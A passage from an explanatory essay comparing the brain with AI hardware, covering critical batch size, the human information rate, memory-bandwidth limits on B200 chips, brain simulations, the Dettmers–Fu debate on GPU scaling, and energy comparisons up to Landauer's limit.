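Here *D* is the number of training tokens, not the depth. For 1 billion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch of about 390,000 tokens, and training at that batch size takes about 2,600 steps. For 100 billion tokens, the critical batch is about 3.4 million tokens, and training takes about 29,500 steps. A hundred times more data allows a batch nearly nine times larger, but also makes the chain of steps more than eleven times longer. A larger network doesn't lengthen the chain in the same way. *How to Allocate Your Tokens* (2026) proposes a formula in which the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, at a given batch size, hardly depends on the network's size.

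These numbers also depend on how researchers train the network and how much extra loss they accept. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, Zhang's formula gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs of that length with a different training method. Batches from 256,000 to 1 million tokens gave losses within 0.001 of each other. A batch of 2 million tokens gave a loss within 0.004 of those, so it was apparently below the critical size.

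Even within the measured limits, training can use very large clusters. It takes roughly 6 operations per weight for each token, so a network with a trillion weights would need about 1e20 operations for a batch of 17 million tokens. A cluster of 10,000 B200s running at their peak 8-bit speed would take a little over two seconds to complete that step. This assumes that the OLMo result holds for much larger networks, which Merrill and colleagues didn't test. Engineers can also divide the network among chips, which adds parallelism without enlarging the batch.

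### Copies that share what they learn

Unlike brains, chips can divide a batch of examples and apply the same average change to every copy of the network, so each copy also learns from examples that only the others processed.

Digital computers keep software separate from hardware, so any suitable machine can run the same weights, and what a network has learned survives the loss of the machine that trained it. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" for systems whose weights work only in the particular hardware that learned them and are useless once it fails. Hinton was interested in building such hardware because it might be cheap and use little power.

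The brain is mortal in this sense because one person's synaptic weights suit that person's neurons and connections and would not work in another brain. To pass on knowledge, a person has to speak, write or demonstrate, and the learner has to change their own synapses until they can do something similar. Hinton compares this to distillation, in which engineers train one network to imitate another's outputs without copying its weights. In later talks he argued that digital systems have a major advantage over people because they can share weights directly, so thousands of copies can each learn something different and then combine what they have learned.

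The advantage has limits. Copies that pool their changes at every step are dividing up a batch, so the critical batch size limits them as it does any other training run. Most chatbots in public use don't pool anything while they run, because their weights stay fixed until the developer trains them again. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are far from independent, as they would have to be for Luo's rule that averaging 100 signals makes the error ten times smaller. Copies are most useful for doing many separate tasks or learning many different things.

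### One train of thought

Although the brain's neurons work in parallel, people can mostly think about only one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister estimated that people take in or express information that matters to a task at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Their clearest example is a skilled typist who produces 120 words a minute:

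2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English carries only about 1 bit per character because it is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Other tasks give broadly similar rates. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a champion studied one for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, taking in about 12 bits a second. People memorise binary digits at about 5 bits a second and recognise objects at 30 to 50 bits a second.

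Zheng and Meister calculate that the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, over 100 million times the information rate of human behaviour. They attribute much of the difference to a change from parallel to serial processing. The retina and visual cortex analyse every part of an image at once, but a person follows only one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and called it "a deep mystery" why they can't.

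Critics mostly object that the number leaves out unconscious processes and body movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, 2025). Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in the question, calculates a rate of about 465 bits a second for the body, based on 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, sampled 10 times a second.

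That calculation treats all positions as equally likely and independent, but a walking person's left knee is highly predictable from the right one and from where both were a moment ago. Zheng and Meister avoided the same mistake with the typist by accounting for how predictable English is instead of counting the keys. Sauerbrei's objection is harder to answer, because keeping one's balance on rough ground requires many corrections that nobody has measured in this way. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. Hitting a key harder doesn't count, because the text stays the same. The result depends on which task the researcher chooses and what counts as a different outcome.

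The estimate does help explain why Hinton's copies have no human equivalent. A person dictating at 10 bits a second would need about 25,000 years to get through a trillion 8-bit weights. This overstates the machine's advantage, since many of those bits are redundant, but even a much smaller set of weights would take far longer than a lifetime.

But a rate of 10 bits a second doesn't show that a small computer could replace a brain, because a small output can take a lot of computation. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, and a chess program that examines billions of positions before it moves produces no more.

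## Is arithmetic or the movement of data the tighter limit on machines?

If each synaptic event takes one addition, a B200 has enough arithmetic capacity for about twenty human brains. But it can't store the synaptic weights of even one brain, and it reads weights from its memory far more slowly than its circuits could use them. For a program modelled on the brain, storing and moving data are therefore usually tighter limits than arithmetic. Large AI models have the same problem, though engineers avoid much of it by using each weight in many calculations every time a chip reads it.

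### Why a chip has to fetch its weights

In the brain, only spikes have to travel, because each weight is a physical feature of its synapse. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites work by Holler and colleagues, who combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons fires once a second, 86 billion spikes act on about 1e14 weights every second without any of the weights having to move.

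To use a weight, a B200 copies it from memory to the arithmetic circuits. The chip soon overwrites the copy with other data, so it has to fetch the weight again the next time the program needs it. Computer scientists call this the von Neumann bottleneck, because von Neumann's 1945 computer design separated the memory from the processor.

Memory takes up space, so a chip can't keep all the weights close to its arithmetic circuits. Tim Dettmers, who in 2015 estimated the brain's computing power at 1e21 FLOP/s, discusses this in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He points out that a chip's larger caches, which store data in current use, are built with the same technology as the smaller ones but are slower because their contents are further from the circuits on average. Smaller transistors have also improved the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than that of moving data. Dettmers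 thinks a manufacturer could easily put 1e19 FLOP/s on one chip, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

The B200 can already do arithmetic far faster than it can read data from memory. It can do 2.25e15 pairs of 8-bit multiplications and additions per second, but can read only 7.7e12 bytes per second. To keep all its arithmetic circuits busy, a program has to use each one-byte weight about 290 times per read, whereas a synaptic event uses a weight once.

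### A brain's weights on B200 chips

Suppose a brain has 1e14 synapses, each of which has a one-byte weight and receives one spike per second. A B200 GPU has 180 gigabytes of memory.

| Task | Amount | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Store every weight | 1e14 bytes | About 560 |
| Read one weight per synaptic event | 1e14 bytes per second | 13 |
| Do one addition per synaptic event | 1e14 additions per second | 0.04 |
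| Read every weight each millisecond | 1e17 bytes per second | About 13,000 |
| Do one addition per synapse each millisecond | 1e17 additions per second | 44 |

Other descriptions of the B200 give 192 gigabytes of memory and 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which would lower the figures for storing and reading by about 5%. With 1e15 synapses, every figure in the table would be ten times higher.

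If the program reads weights only when spikes arrive, storage is the tightest limit. The 560 chips that hold the weights can read them 43 times as fast as the program requires. If the program reads every weight each millisecond, reading becomes the tightest limit. A B200 takes about 23 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so the same 560 chips would simulate the brain about 23 times slower than real time. Arithmetic is not the tightest limit in either case.

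These figures are idealised, mostly in the machine's favour. For example, they leave out the space needed to record which neurons each synapse connects. Giving each of 86 billion neurons its own number takes 37 bits, or about 5 bytes. If the program stores the receiving neuron's number with every weight, each synapse takes 6 bytes instead of 1, and simulating the brain takes about 3,300 chips. Using shorter numbers for nearby neurons could save some space.

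Reading scattered weights is also inefficient. A GPU usually fetches at least 32 bytes at a time, even if the program needs only one. Storing the weights of a neuron's outgoing synapses together would help, because a spike uses all of them. But if a neuron's roughly 1,200 synapses are spread at random over 560 chips, each chip holds only about two of them, so most of what it reads is useless. In the worst case, where each fetch supplies only one useful weight, reading the weights would take the bandwidth of about 400 chips instead of 13.

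Spikes also have to travel between chips. The 560 chips would occupy 70 boards, and with random connections a typical neuron would have about 17 synapses on each board. Every board would therefore have to receive nearly every spike in the brain:

86 billion spikes per second × 5 bytes ≈ 0.43 terabytes per second

That traffic is more than half of the 0.8 terabytes per second that NVIDIA gives for a board's network connection. At an average of 10 spikes per second, the traffic would be several times the connection's capacity. Real neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, so a program could reduce the traffic by putting neighbouring neurons on the same board.

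The example also leaves out learning. If every event changes a weight, the chip has to write the new value back to memory, which roughly doubles the data it moves.

### Sharing each reading among many users

A language model uses each weight once per token, much as a synaptic event uses its synapse's weight once. But a company that runs a chatbot can batch many users' requests, so that the chip reads a weight once and applies it to the next token of every user in the batch.

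For example, a model with 100 billion one-byte weights fits in the memory of one B200. To produce a token for one user, the chip needs 13 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.044 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. A larger batch adds arithmetic, but the chip still reads the weights only once per step. If the chip can read and calculate at the same time, each step takes as long as the slower of the two.

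| Users in the batch | Reading weights (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.044 | 77 | 77 |
| 100 | 13 | 4.4 | 77 | 7,700 |
| 300 | 13 | 13 | 75 | 22,500 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 44 | 22.5 | 22,500 |

Up to about 300 users, each additional user adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. Beyond that, total output stops growing and everyone's answers slow down. StationLM's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, a summary of an interview with the chip designer Reiner Pope, gives this trade-off between cost and delay as the reason companies sell more expensive "fast" versions of their models. It puts the best batch size at 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, regardless of model size. This is higher than 300 partly because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. If each token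 uses an eighth of the weights, a batch has to be eight times larger for each weight the chip reads to be used by as many tokens.

Batching helps less with data that users can't share. A language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation in a key-value cache, and reads them again for each new token. In the example, the weights leave 80 gigabytes free. If each conversation needs 1 gigabyte, only 80 users fit, and the chip reads all 180 gigabytes of weights and caches each time it produces one token for every user. This takes 23 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than 4, so the circuits are busy only about 15% of the time. Dettmers considers moving these caches efficiently one of the most important problems in AI infrastructure.

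He also argues that large models are cheap to run only for a company with many users, because the most efficient setups need many GPUs and enough requests to keep them busy. He thinks this is why models that anyone can download have had less impact than people expected. He believes better software could solve this problem, which would take away much of the largest AI companies' advantage.

A single brain-like system couldn't use batching this way, because it has only one stream of experience. To use each weight 290 times each time it was read from memory, the system would need the inputs for many future steps in advance, but those inputs depend partly on what it does now. A language model can process a long question this way because all the words already exist, but it can't generate its answer this way.

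Running many copies of the same brain would help little if the program reads weights only when neurons fire. At one spike per second, a neuron fires in only one of every 1,000 milliseconds, so two copies rarely need the same weights at the same moment. Unless the copies' activity were similar, the chip would have to run about 290,000 of them to use each weight 290 times per reading. If the copies learned from separate experiences, their weights would diverge and they could no longer share a reading.

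The comparison therefore favours the brain most when a machine must imitate its sparse, irregular activity. Existing chips run language models more easily because these models do the same calculation with the same weights for many users at once. A system with a different design might also need fewer weights or use them more often, so the 560 chips are not necessarily a minimum for human-level AI.

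### Simulations the size of a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds that memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does. For a mouse, it estimates 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. That comes to about 1e14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes for the whole brain. A single Blackwell Ultra, a later version of the B200, is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing the simulated brain would take four to seven of them. The report gives no estimate for interconnect bandwidth, because the requirement depends on the hardware and on wiring that nobody has fully mapped.

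At the same figures per neuron, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), enough to fill 7,000 to 14,000 B200s. The arithmetic would take 2.6e16 to 3.4e17 FLOP/s, which is the peak speed of about 350 to 4,600 B200s using 32-bit numbers, as many brain simulations do. Memory is still the tighter limit, but at the upper end of both ranges the difference is only a factor of three. The imbalance therefore comes partly from assuming that 8-bit numbers are precise enough.

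In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2024), Lu and colleagues used 14,012 GPUs to simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, with connections arranged with the help of brain scans. In 2025, a team that included Tadashi Yamazaki and Anton Arkhipov simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Their model had far fewer neurons but simulated each in much more detail.

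| | Lu and colleagues | Yamazaki, Arkhipov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Human | Mouse cortex |
| Neurons | 86 billion | About 9 million |
| Synapses | 47.8 trillion | About 26 billion |
| Neuron model | Point neurons | Branching neurons made of many compartments |
| Time to simulate one second | About 65 to 120 seconds, depending on firing rates | About 32 seconds |

Lu's network had about 560 synapses per neuron, fewer than the 1,000 to 10,000 in most estimates for the human brain. Arithmetic doesn't seem to have been the bottleneck. If its neurons fired 30 times a second and each simulated second took only 65 seconds to compute, each GPU would have handled about 1.6 billion synaptic events per second. GPUs used for scientific computing can perform trillions of operations per second. Lu and colleagues also built a two-level system for routing spikes between GPUs, which suggests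 that communication was a major concern.

The mouse simulation is harder to classify. Simulating a neuron with many compartments takes more arithmetic for each spike it sends or receives, so adding detail shifts the bottleneck back towards processing power. Someone who thinks dendrites are essential therefore has more reason to worry about FLOP/s than someone who thinks point neurons are enough.

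Neither simulation reproduces an individual brain. Lu and colleagues matched the slow changes in blood oxygen that scanners measure in a resting person, but many different networks could produce the same changes. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes human-scale simulations as tests of feasibility. They show that computers can hold and update that many simple neurons, and would show this even if all the connections were wrong.

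### The worm that nobody can emulate

Researchers still can't faithfully emulate the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans*, and hardware isn't the obstacle. Even if simulating each neuron required Beniaguev and colleagues' inefficient convolutional network, at 2e10 FLOP/s per cell, the whole worm would take only 6e12 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of one B200's speed with 32-bit numbers.

Researchers lack data. The original wiring diagram combined parts of several worms. Newer maps come from single animals, but a map of the connections doesn't show how strongly each neuron affects the others. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Randi and colleagues tested 23,433 pairs of neurons by activating one with light and watching the other's response. The signals often differed from the wiring diagram's predictions, because neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside synapses.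 The worm's genes encode more than 300 small signalling proteins of this kind, called neuropeptides.

Recordings of the worm's activity are also incomplete, and no large dataset covers 90% of its neurons. One of the larger datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, recorded in 16-minute sessions with fewer than two measurements a second.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the worm from its ion channels up to its movements. Recordings exist for only a small subset of the worm's channels, so the project had to infer many values from other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but in the version the report describes, signals pass only from the neurons to the body. The simulation also can't yet reproduce some of the worm's behaviour, such as following chemicals or learning.

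BAAIWorm (2024) added this feedback from the body. It simulates 136 neurons in detail, including 14 types of ion channel, and the simulated worm moves towards its goal in a realistic zigzag. But its developers could check the model against electrical recordings for only five neurons, and estimated the others by grouping cells with similar functions.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) instead trained artificial neural networks to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings of 284 animals, without modelling its biology. The best networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Based on how quickly the predictions improved with more data, they calculated that extending them from 20 time steps to 180 would take about 30 times as much data, or recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

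Collecting the data needed to simulate a mammal's brain may itself be an enormous computing problem. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that images of a mouse brain, detailed enough to trace every connection, would take up about 1 exabyte (a million terabytes), at least 500,000 times as much storage as the simulated brain. More GPU memory would let researchers run larger models, but they would still need to find the values to put in them.

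### Dividing a training run among chips

Memory bandwidth is less of a problem when training an AI model, because a training batch contains so many examples that the chip uses each weight many times each time it reads that weight from memory. But the largest models need thousands of chips, which have to send partial results to each other.

Most of the work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. To multiply two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, a chip does about *n*³ multiplications and additions but moves only 3*n*² numbers: two tables in and one out. The amount of arithmetic per number moved is therefore

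*n*³ / 3*n*² = *n*/3

The chip uses each number in more calculations when the table is larger. For a B200 working with 8-bit numbers, the smallest table that keeps the arithmetic circuits fully busy depends on where the numbers come from. The rates below are NVIDIA's figures for an eight-chip board, divided by eight.

| Source of the numbers | Terabytes per second for each chip | Smallest value of *n* |
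|---|---|---|
| The chip's own memory | 7.7 | About 900 |
| Other chips on the same board | 1.8 | About 3,800 |
| Chips on other boards | 0.1 | About 68,000 |

Using more chips to finish the same calculation sooner makes each chip's tables smaller. If engineers use eight times as many chips and halve each dimension of every chip's share, each chip does an eighth as much arithmetic but moves a quarter as much data. If they keep adding chips, the chips eventually spend most of their time waiting for data. Programmers can delay this by choosing carefully which results to exchange and by sending some results while the chips are still calculating others.

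In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a training run could get if it had to finish within three months. On their baseline assumptions, data movement would start to reduce efficiency significantly in runs above about 1e28 FLOP, and runs above about 1e31 FLOP would be infeasible even at low efficiency. The first limit was about 100 times larger than the largest training run at the time, and they expected companies to reach it in about three years, in late 2027.

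A three-month training run of 1e28 FLOP would need about 290,000 B200s at their peak 8-bit speed, or about 1.4 million if they ran at a fifth of that speed. The upper limit of 1e31 FLOP comes from delays that extra bandwidth can't remove. Even a very short message takes time to travel between chips, and the steps of training must happen one after another.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph noted that much larger runs might be possible with larger batches, or with networks that have fewer and wider layers. Both changes give each chip more computation to do between exchanges of data. Merrill and colleagues found that the usual shortcut underestimates the critical batch size, which is somewhat encouraging, although they studied much smaller models. The estimate of 1e28 is best read as the point where present methods start to become wasteful, and better methods could move it.

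### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of AI hardware

Dettmers drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the difficulty of moving data. He is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI who has worked on running AI models with low-precision numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argued that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully and that AI companies have only one or two years of scaling left.

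He claims that GPUs reached their best performance for the price around 2018. He argues that later improvements came from features that engineers could add only once: 16-bit numbers, special circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, high-bandwidth memory, hardware that copies data more efficiently, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thinks this list is now nearly complete. Using even fewer bits would mean trading speed against memory use, with no clear gain. Companies can still improve how they connect chips within racks and data centres, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

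This matters because, Dettmers claims, steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. For years, exponential improvement in GPUs offset much of that growth, so companies could sustain steady progress with roughly steady increases in cost. If GPUs stop improving, costs will have to grow exponentially, which he thinks will soon become physically impossible. He doesn't expect new software designs to keep progress steady either, because he considers the transformer, the design behind most language models, close to the physical optimum. It combines calculations on nearby information with the gathering of distant information, and he thinks any system that processes information has to do both.

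Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, replied within days. He has a commercial interest in the question because he also leads a team at Together AI, which sells AI computing. In his reply, summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the physical constraints are real but argues that today's systems are far from reaching them. Major training runs often achieve only about 20% of the chips' theoretical FLOP/s, and systems that answer users' requests often achieve less than 10%. He also points out that today's models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet show what clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest chips can do.

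Fu's figures are evidence that better software could help, but they are consistent with Dettmers's explanation. Chips often fall short of their theoretical speed because they are waiting for data. In the batching example, a B200 with 80 long conversations used about 15% of its arithmetic capacity, even though the software wasted nothing. Raising that figure would require smaller caches or faster memory, since the arithmetic circuits already have spare capacity.

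Dettmers counts 4-bit numbers as the last of the one-off gains, while Fu counts training with them as a gain most companies have yet to make. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that its 4-bit format made training 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit numbers for a model with 405 billion weights, and tripled peak output when running models. The language model DeepSeek-R1 lost only about one percentage point on two tests of knowledge and reasoning after conversion to the format. But in one comparison, a competing 4-bit format needed 36% more training data to reach the same result. This supports Dettmers's view that the choice of format already matters a great deal at 4 bits and that going lower would be difficult.

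The possible gains from Fu's proposals are large but limited. Raising training efficiency from 20% to 50% would make training 2.5 times as fast, and NVIDIA's factor of 1.9 would bring the total gain to nearly fivefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed in their forecast that the largest training runs would grow a hundredfold in three years, or by a factor of about 4.6 a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about one year of growth. Even 100% efficiency, combined with NVIDIA's factor, would give less than a tenfold gain, or about a year and a half of growth. Fu may therefore be right about the next few years without showing that progress can continue at the same rate after that.

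Dettmers's argument also has weak points. He gives no figures for his claim that performance for the price peaked in 2018. His list of one-off features could equally be evidence that engineers keep finding new ways to improve chips after the old ones run out. He responds that ideas within a field become more alike, so each new one adds less, but this general pattern doesn't show that ideas for GPUs have already run out. He also concedes that high-bandwidth memory can still get faster. If moving data is the main limit on AI chips, faster memory would improve them meaningfully even if the arithmetic circuits stayed the same.

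The two appeared together in January 2026 on the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. According to the episode's notes, they agreed that AI's impact will depend on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it, and they discussed more varied chips, smaller specialised models and alternatives to the transformer. Some of those alternatives, called state-space models, summarise everything so far in a store of fixed size, so they don't have to reread a key-value cache that grows with every token. They are a direct test of Dettmers's claim that the transformer is nearly optimal. If they worked as well as transformers on long texts, companies could get more from existing memory bandwidth.

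The hardware argument alone also can't establish the claim in Dettmers's title. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do everything humans can, including physical work, and much of his case against it is that robots learn slowly from data that is expensive to collect. A limit on GPUs would slow a company building AI only for mental work, but it would prevent human-level performance at that work only if reaching it takes more computation than companies can still add.

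## What does the brain's low energy use show about AI hardware?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a B200 on up to 1,000, while the largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. A 200-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 10 million brains. People often take such ratios as a sign that AI is on the wrong track or will run short of electricity before it can match people.

The brain uses a lot of energy for its size. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) says it makes up roughly 2% of a person's weight but uses roughly 20% of their energy, or closer to 50% in infants. If the brain's 20 watts are a fifth of the total, an adult's whole body runs on about 100 watts.

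A watt is one joule of energy per second, so it measures how fast a system uses energy, not how much it gets done. To compare efficiency, we have to divide power by some measure of output. The brain looks millions of times better than a chip on some measures and worse on others.

### Energy per operation

At its peak, a B200 does 4.5e12 8-bit operations a second for each watt. The brain's figure depends on how many operations a second it would take to match the brain, and the estimates differ most on that number.

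| FLOP/s that would match a brain | Power for B200s at peak speed | Compared with 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 2.2 watts | About a ninth |
| 1e15 | 220 watts | 11 times |
| 1e17 | 22 kilowatts | 1,100 times |
| 1e21 | 220 megawatts | 11 million times |

If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, as Carlsmith thought likely, the brain is about ten times as energy-efficient as the chip. If the bottom of his main range is enough, the chip is already more efficient than the brain.

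Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, estimated that the brain performs about 20 trillion synaptic events a second per watt. (The paper lists 500 billion synapses, but the result requires 500 trillion.) Most of the more than 100 AI chips he compared do fewer operations a second per watt, some by many orders of magnitude. Chips that use 4-bit and 8-bit numbers come much closer, and the B200 reaches 9 trillion with 4-bit numbers. The comparison assumes that a synaptic event is equivalent to one operation on a chip, which nobody has established.

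The ratio also changes as chips improve. *You're a Dim Bulb* (Zimmer, 2006) reported Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen's estimate that the brain performs 1e16 synaptic events a second on 10 watts, and that an equally powerful computer would need a gigawatt. Two or three B200s now do 1e16 8-bit operations a second on less than 3 kilowatts. These operations may not be equivalent to the ones Boahen had in mind, but the fall from a gigawatt to a few kilowatts is too large for a change in precision alone to explain.

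### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp also compared how much energy people and language models use to produce language. People converse at about 100 to 300 words a minute. At two tokens per word, that is 3 to 10 tokens a second, so the brain uses 2 to 6 joules per token and the whole body uses 10 to 30 joules. He found that language models running on an Nvidia A10, an older and fairly ordinary GPU, used a similar amount or less.

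The models in his comparison only had to score at least as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model that often lost the thread of its own text. His result therefore doesn't show that an A10 matches a person's understanding of language for the same energy. Better models are usually larger and use more energy per token, but newer chips and batching work in the other direction. The idealised model from the previous section, with 100 billion weights on one B200, shows how much batching matters:

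- one user: 1,000 watts / 77 tokens per second = 13 joules per token
- 80 users with long conversations: 1,000 / 3,500 = 0.29 joules per token
- 300 users with very short conversations: 1,000 / 22,500 = 0.044 joules per token

Including the rest of the server would nearly double these figures. Even so, the same chip running the same model uses more energy per token than a brain when it serves one person, and much less when it serves many people at once.

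Tokens are also an imperfect unit of work. A model that reasons in writing may produce 10,000 tokens before it answers a question that a person answers in one sentence. At 0.29 joules each, those tokens take 2,900 joules, enough to run a brain for about two and a half minutes. The model is therefore more efficient only if the person would have needed longer than that to answer.

Olin-Ammentorp doesn't conclude that machines have caught up. He argues that the energy comparison leaves out work that people do for a language model, which receives a question someone has already put into words. A driver who hears a strange rumble from one wheel has to pick it out from the traffic, the weather and the car's normal noise before there is any question to ask.

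### Energy to learn

Comparing the energy used to train an AI model with a brain's 20 watts confuses a total with a rate. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, and about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years if we ignore changes in its power use during childhood.

The blog Foxxe Labs reports that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, a figure from a 2021 study led by David Patterson, and that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 used roughly 21,600. A brain would take about 7,300 and 123,000 years, respectively, to use that much energy. By this measure, people learn far more efficiently. But evolution shaped the brain before birth, and nobody knows how much of the energy used in that process to count toward each person's learning.

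A developer also has to train a model only once, and can then copy it as often as it likes. If Llama's users generated 10 trillion tokens in total, training would add about 8 joules to the energy used per token, or 0.8 joules if they generated 100 trillion.

The brain's advantage is clearer when a system has to keep learning. A person can learn from a single remark within seconds. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that fine-tuning a model, or training it further for a particular purpose, takes 0.1 to 1% as many operations as the original training. For Llama, that would take roughly as much energy as a brain uses in 120 to 1,200 years, although methods that change only a small part of the model use less. Fine-tuning can also make a model lose some of its general knowledge.

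### Where the energy goes

Cells get their energy from ATP, a molecule they make from glucose and oxygen. Neurons use much of it to pump back the ions that cross their membranes during signaling. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, argued that spikes use so much energy that the supply limits how many neurons in the cortex can be strongly active together. According to Zimmer, the cortex has enough energy for only about 1% of its neurons to be active at any time.

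Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the cortex's energy budget between computation (working out a neuron's response) and communication (sending the result to other cells). They counted spikes and the other costs of long-distance signalling as communication. They attributed about 0.1 watts of ATP to computation and about 3.5 watts to communication. Much of the rest of the brain's 20 watts goes to regions outside the cortex or turns into heat while cells make ATP.

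The ratio of communication energy to computation energy depends on how one divides the budget. An earlier version of the paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put the ratio at just over 20. The later version halved the estimate for computation but hardly changed the one for communication. Communication dominates in both versions, but the exact figure of 35 deserves less confidence than that general finding.

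Moving data also uses most of the energy on chips. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures from Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, and his colleagues: adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules (2e-14 joules), while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules (1.3e-9 joules), roughly 64,000 times as much.

At full speed, the B200's memory delivers about 1.9 trillion 32-bit numbers a second. If reading each one took 1.3 nanojoules, the memory alone would draw 2,500 watts, but the whole chip draws at most 1,000. Each read can therefore use at most about 0.5 nanojoules, which is still up to 26,000 times the energy of the addition.

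Much of the machine's energy disadvantage comes from memory. In the previous section's example of a brain-sized program, the additions need only about 44 watts, but the 70 servers that store the synaptic weights can draw a megawatt, enough for 50,000 brains. The servers would draw less when mostly idle, but still far more than a brain.

### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so the memory has fewer possible states. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the number of possible states to fall overall, so the surroundings have to gain some, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum is

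*E* = *k*·*T*·ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per degree, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, *E* is about 3e-21 joules. The most bits a brain could erase is therefore

20 watts / 3e-21 joules ≈ 7e21 bits per second

or roughly 1e22. This is the basis of the "limit method" in Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving. If each operation erases one bit, the brain can do at most about 7e21 operations a second. Most useful operations erase more. A program that adds two 8-bit numbers and then discards them starts with 16 bits and ends with about 8, so it erases about 8, and the limit for such additions is nearer 1e21.

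The real number is probably much lower, because 7e21 assumes that the brain spends every joule on erasing bits, with perfect efficiency. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, expects such calculations to overestimate the brain's computing substantially, since a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send one bit along an axon. Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron's computation uses about 1e8 times the physical minimum energy. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel says that the nerves that make a leg kick use far more energy than the minimum for such a simple message, and he thinks the brain's computation is very unlikely to come anywhere near Landauer's limit.

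According to notes published by Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan held a similar view. He compared the method to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. He still found the limit useful for answering people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes. Wolpert likewise thought that anyone who believes the brain needs much more than 1e22 FLOP/s has to address the limit.

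Reversible computing may offer a way around Landauer's limit. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it erases nothing along the way, and the limit doesn't restrict how many operations it can do. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who builds such systems, still considers it reasonable to apply the limit to the brain. Nothing known about neurons suggests that they recover the energy of their signals.

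The limit applies to the computing a brain does, not to the computing a machine needs to simulate it. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 1e25 FLOP/s for emulating the brain's metabolism could be correct even though no brain can perform that many operations a second. But someone who thinks a machine needs 1e25 FLOP/s to do the brain's *tasks* has to explain why it would need over a thousand times as many operations as the brain could perform.

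### Is the brain close to the best possible?

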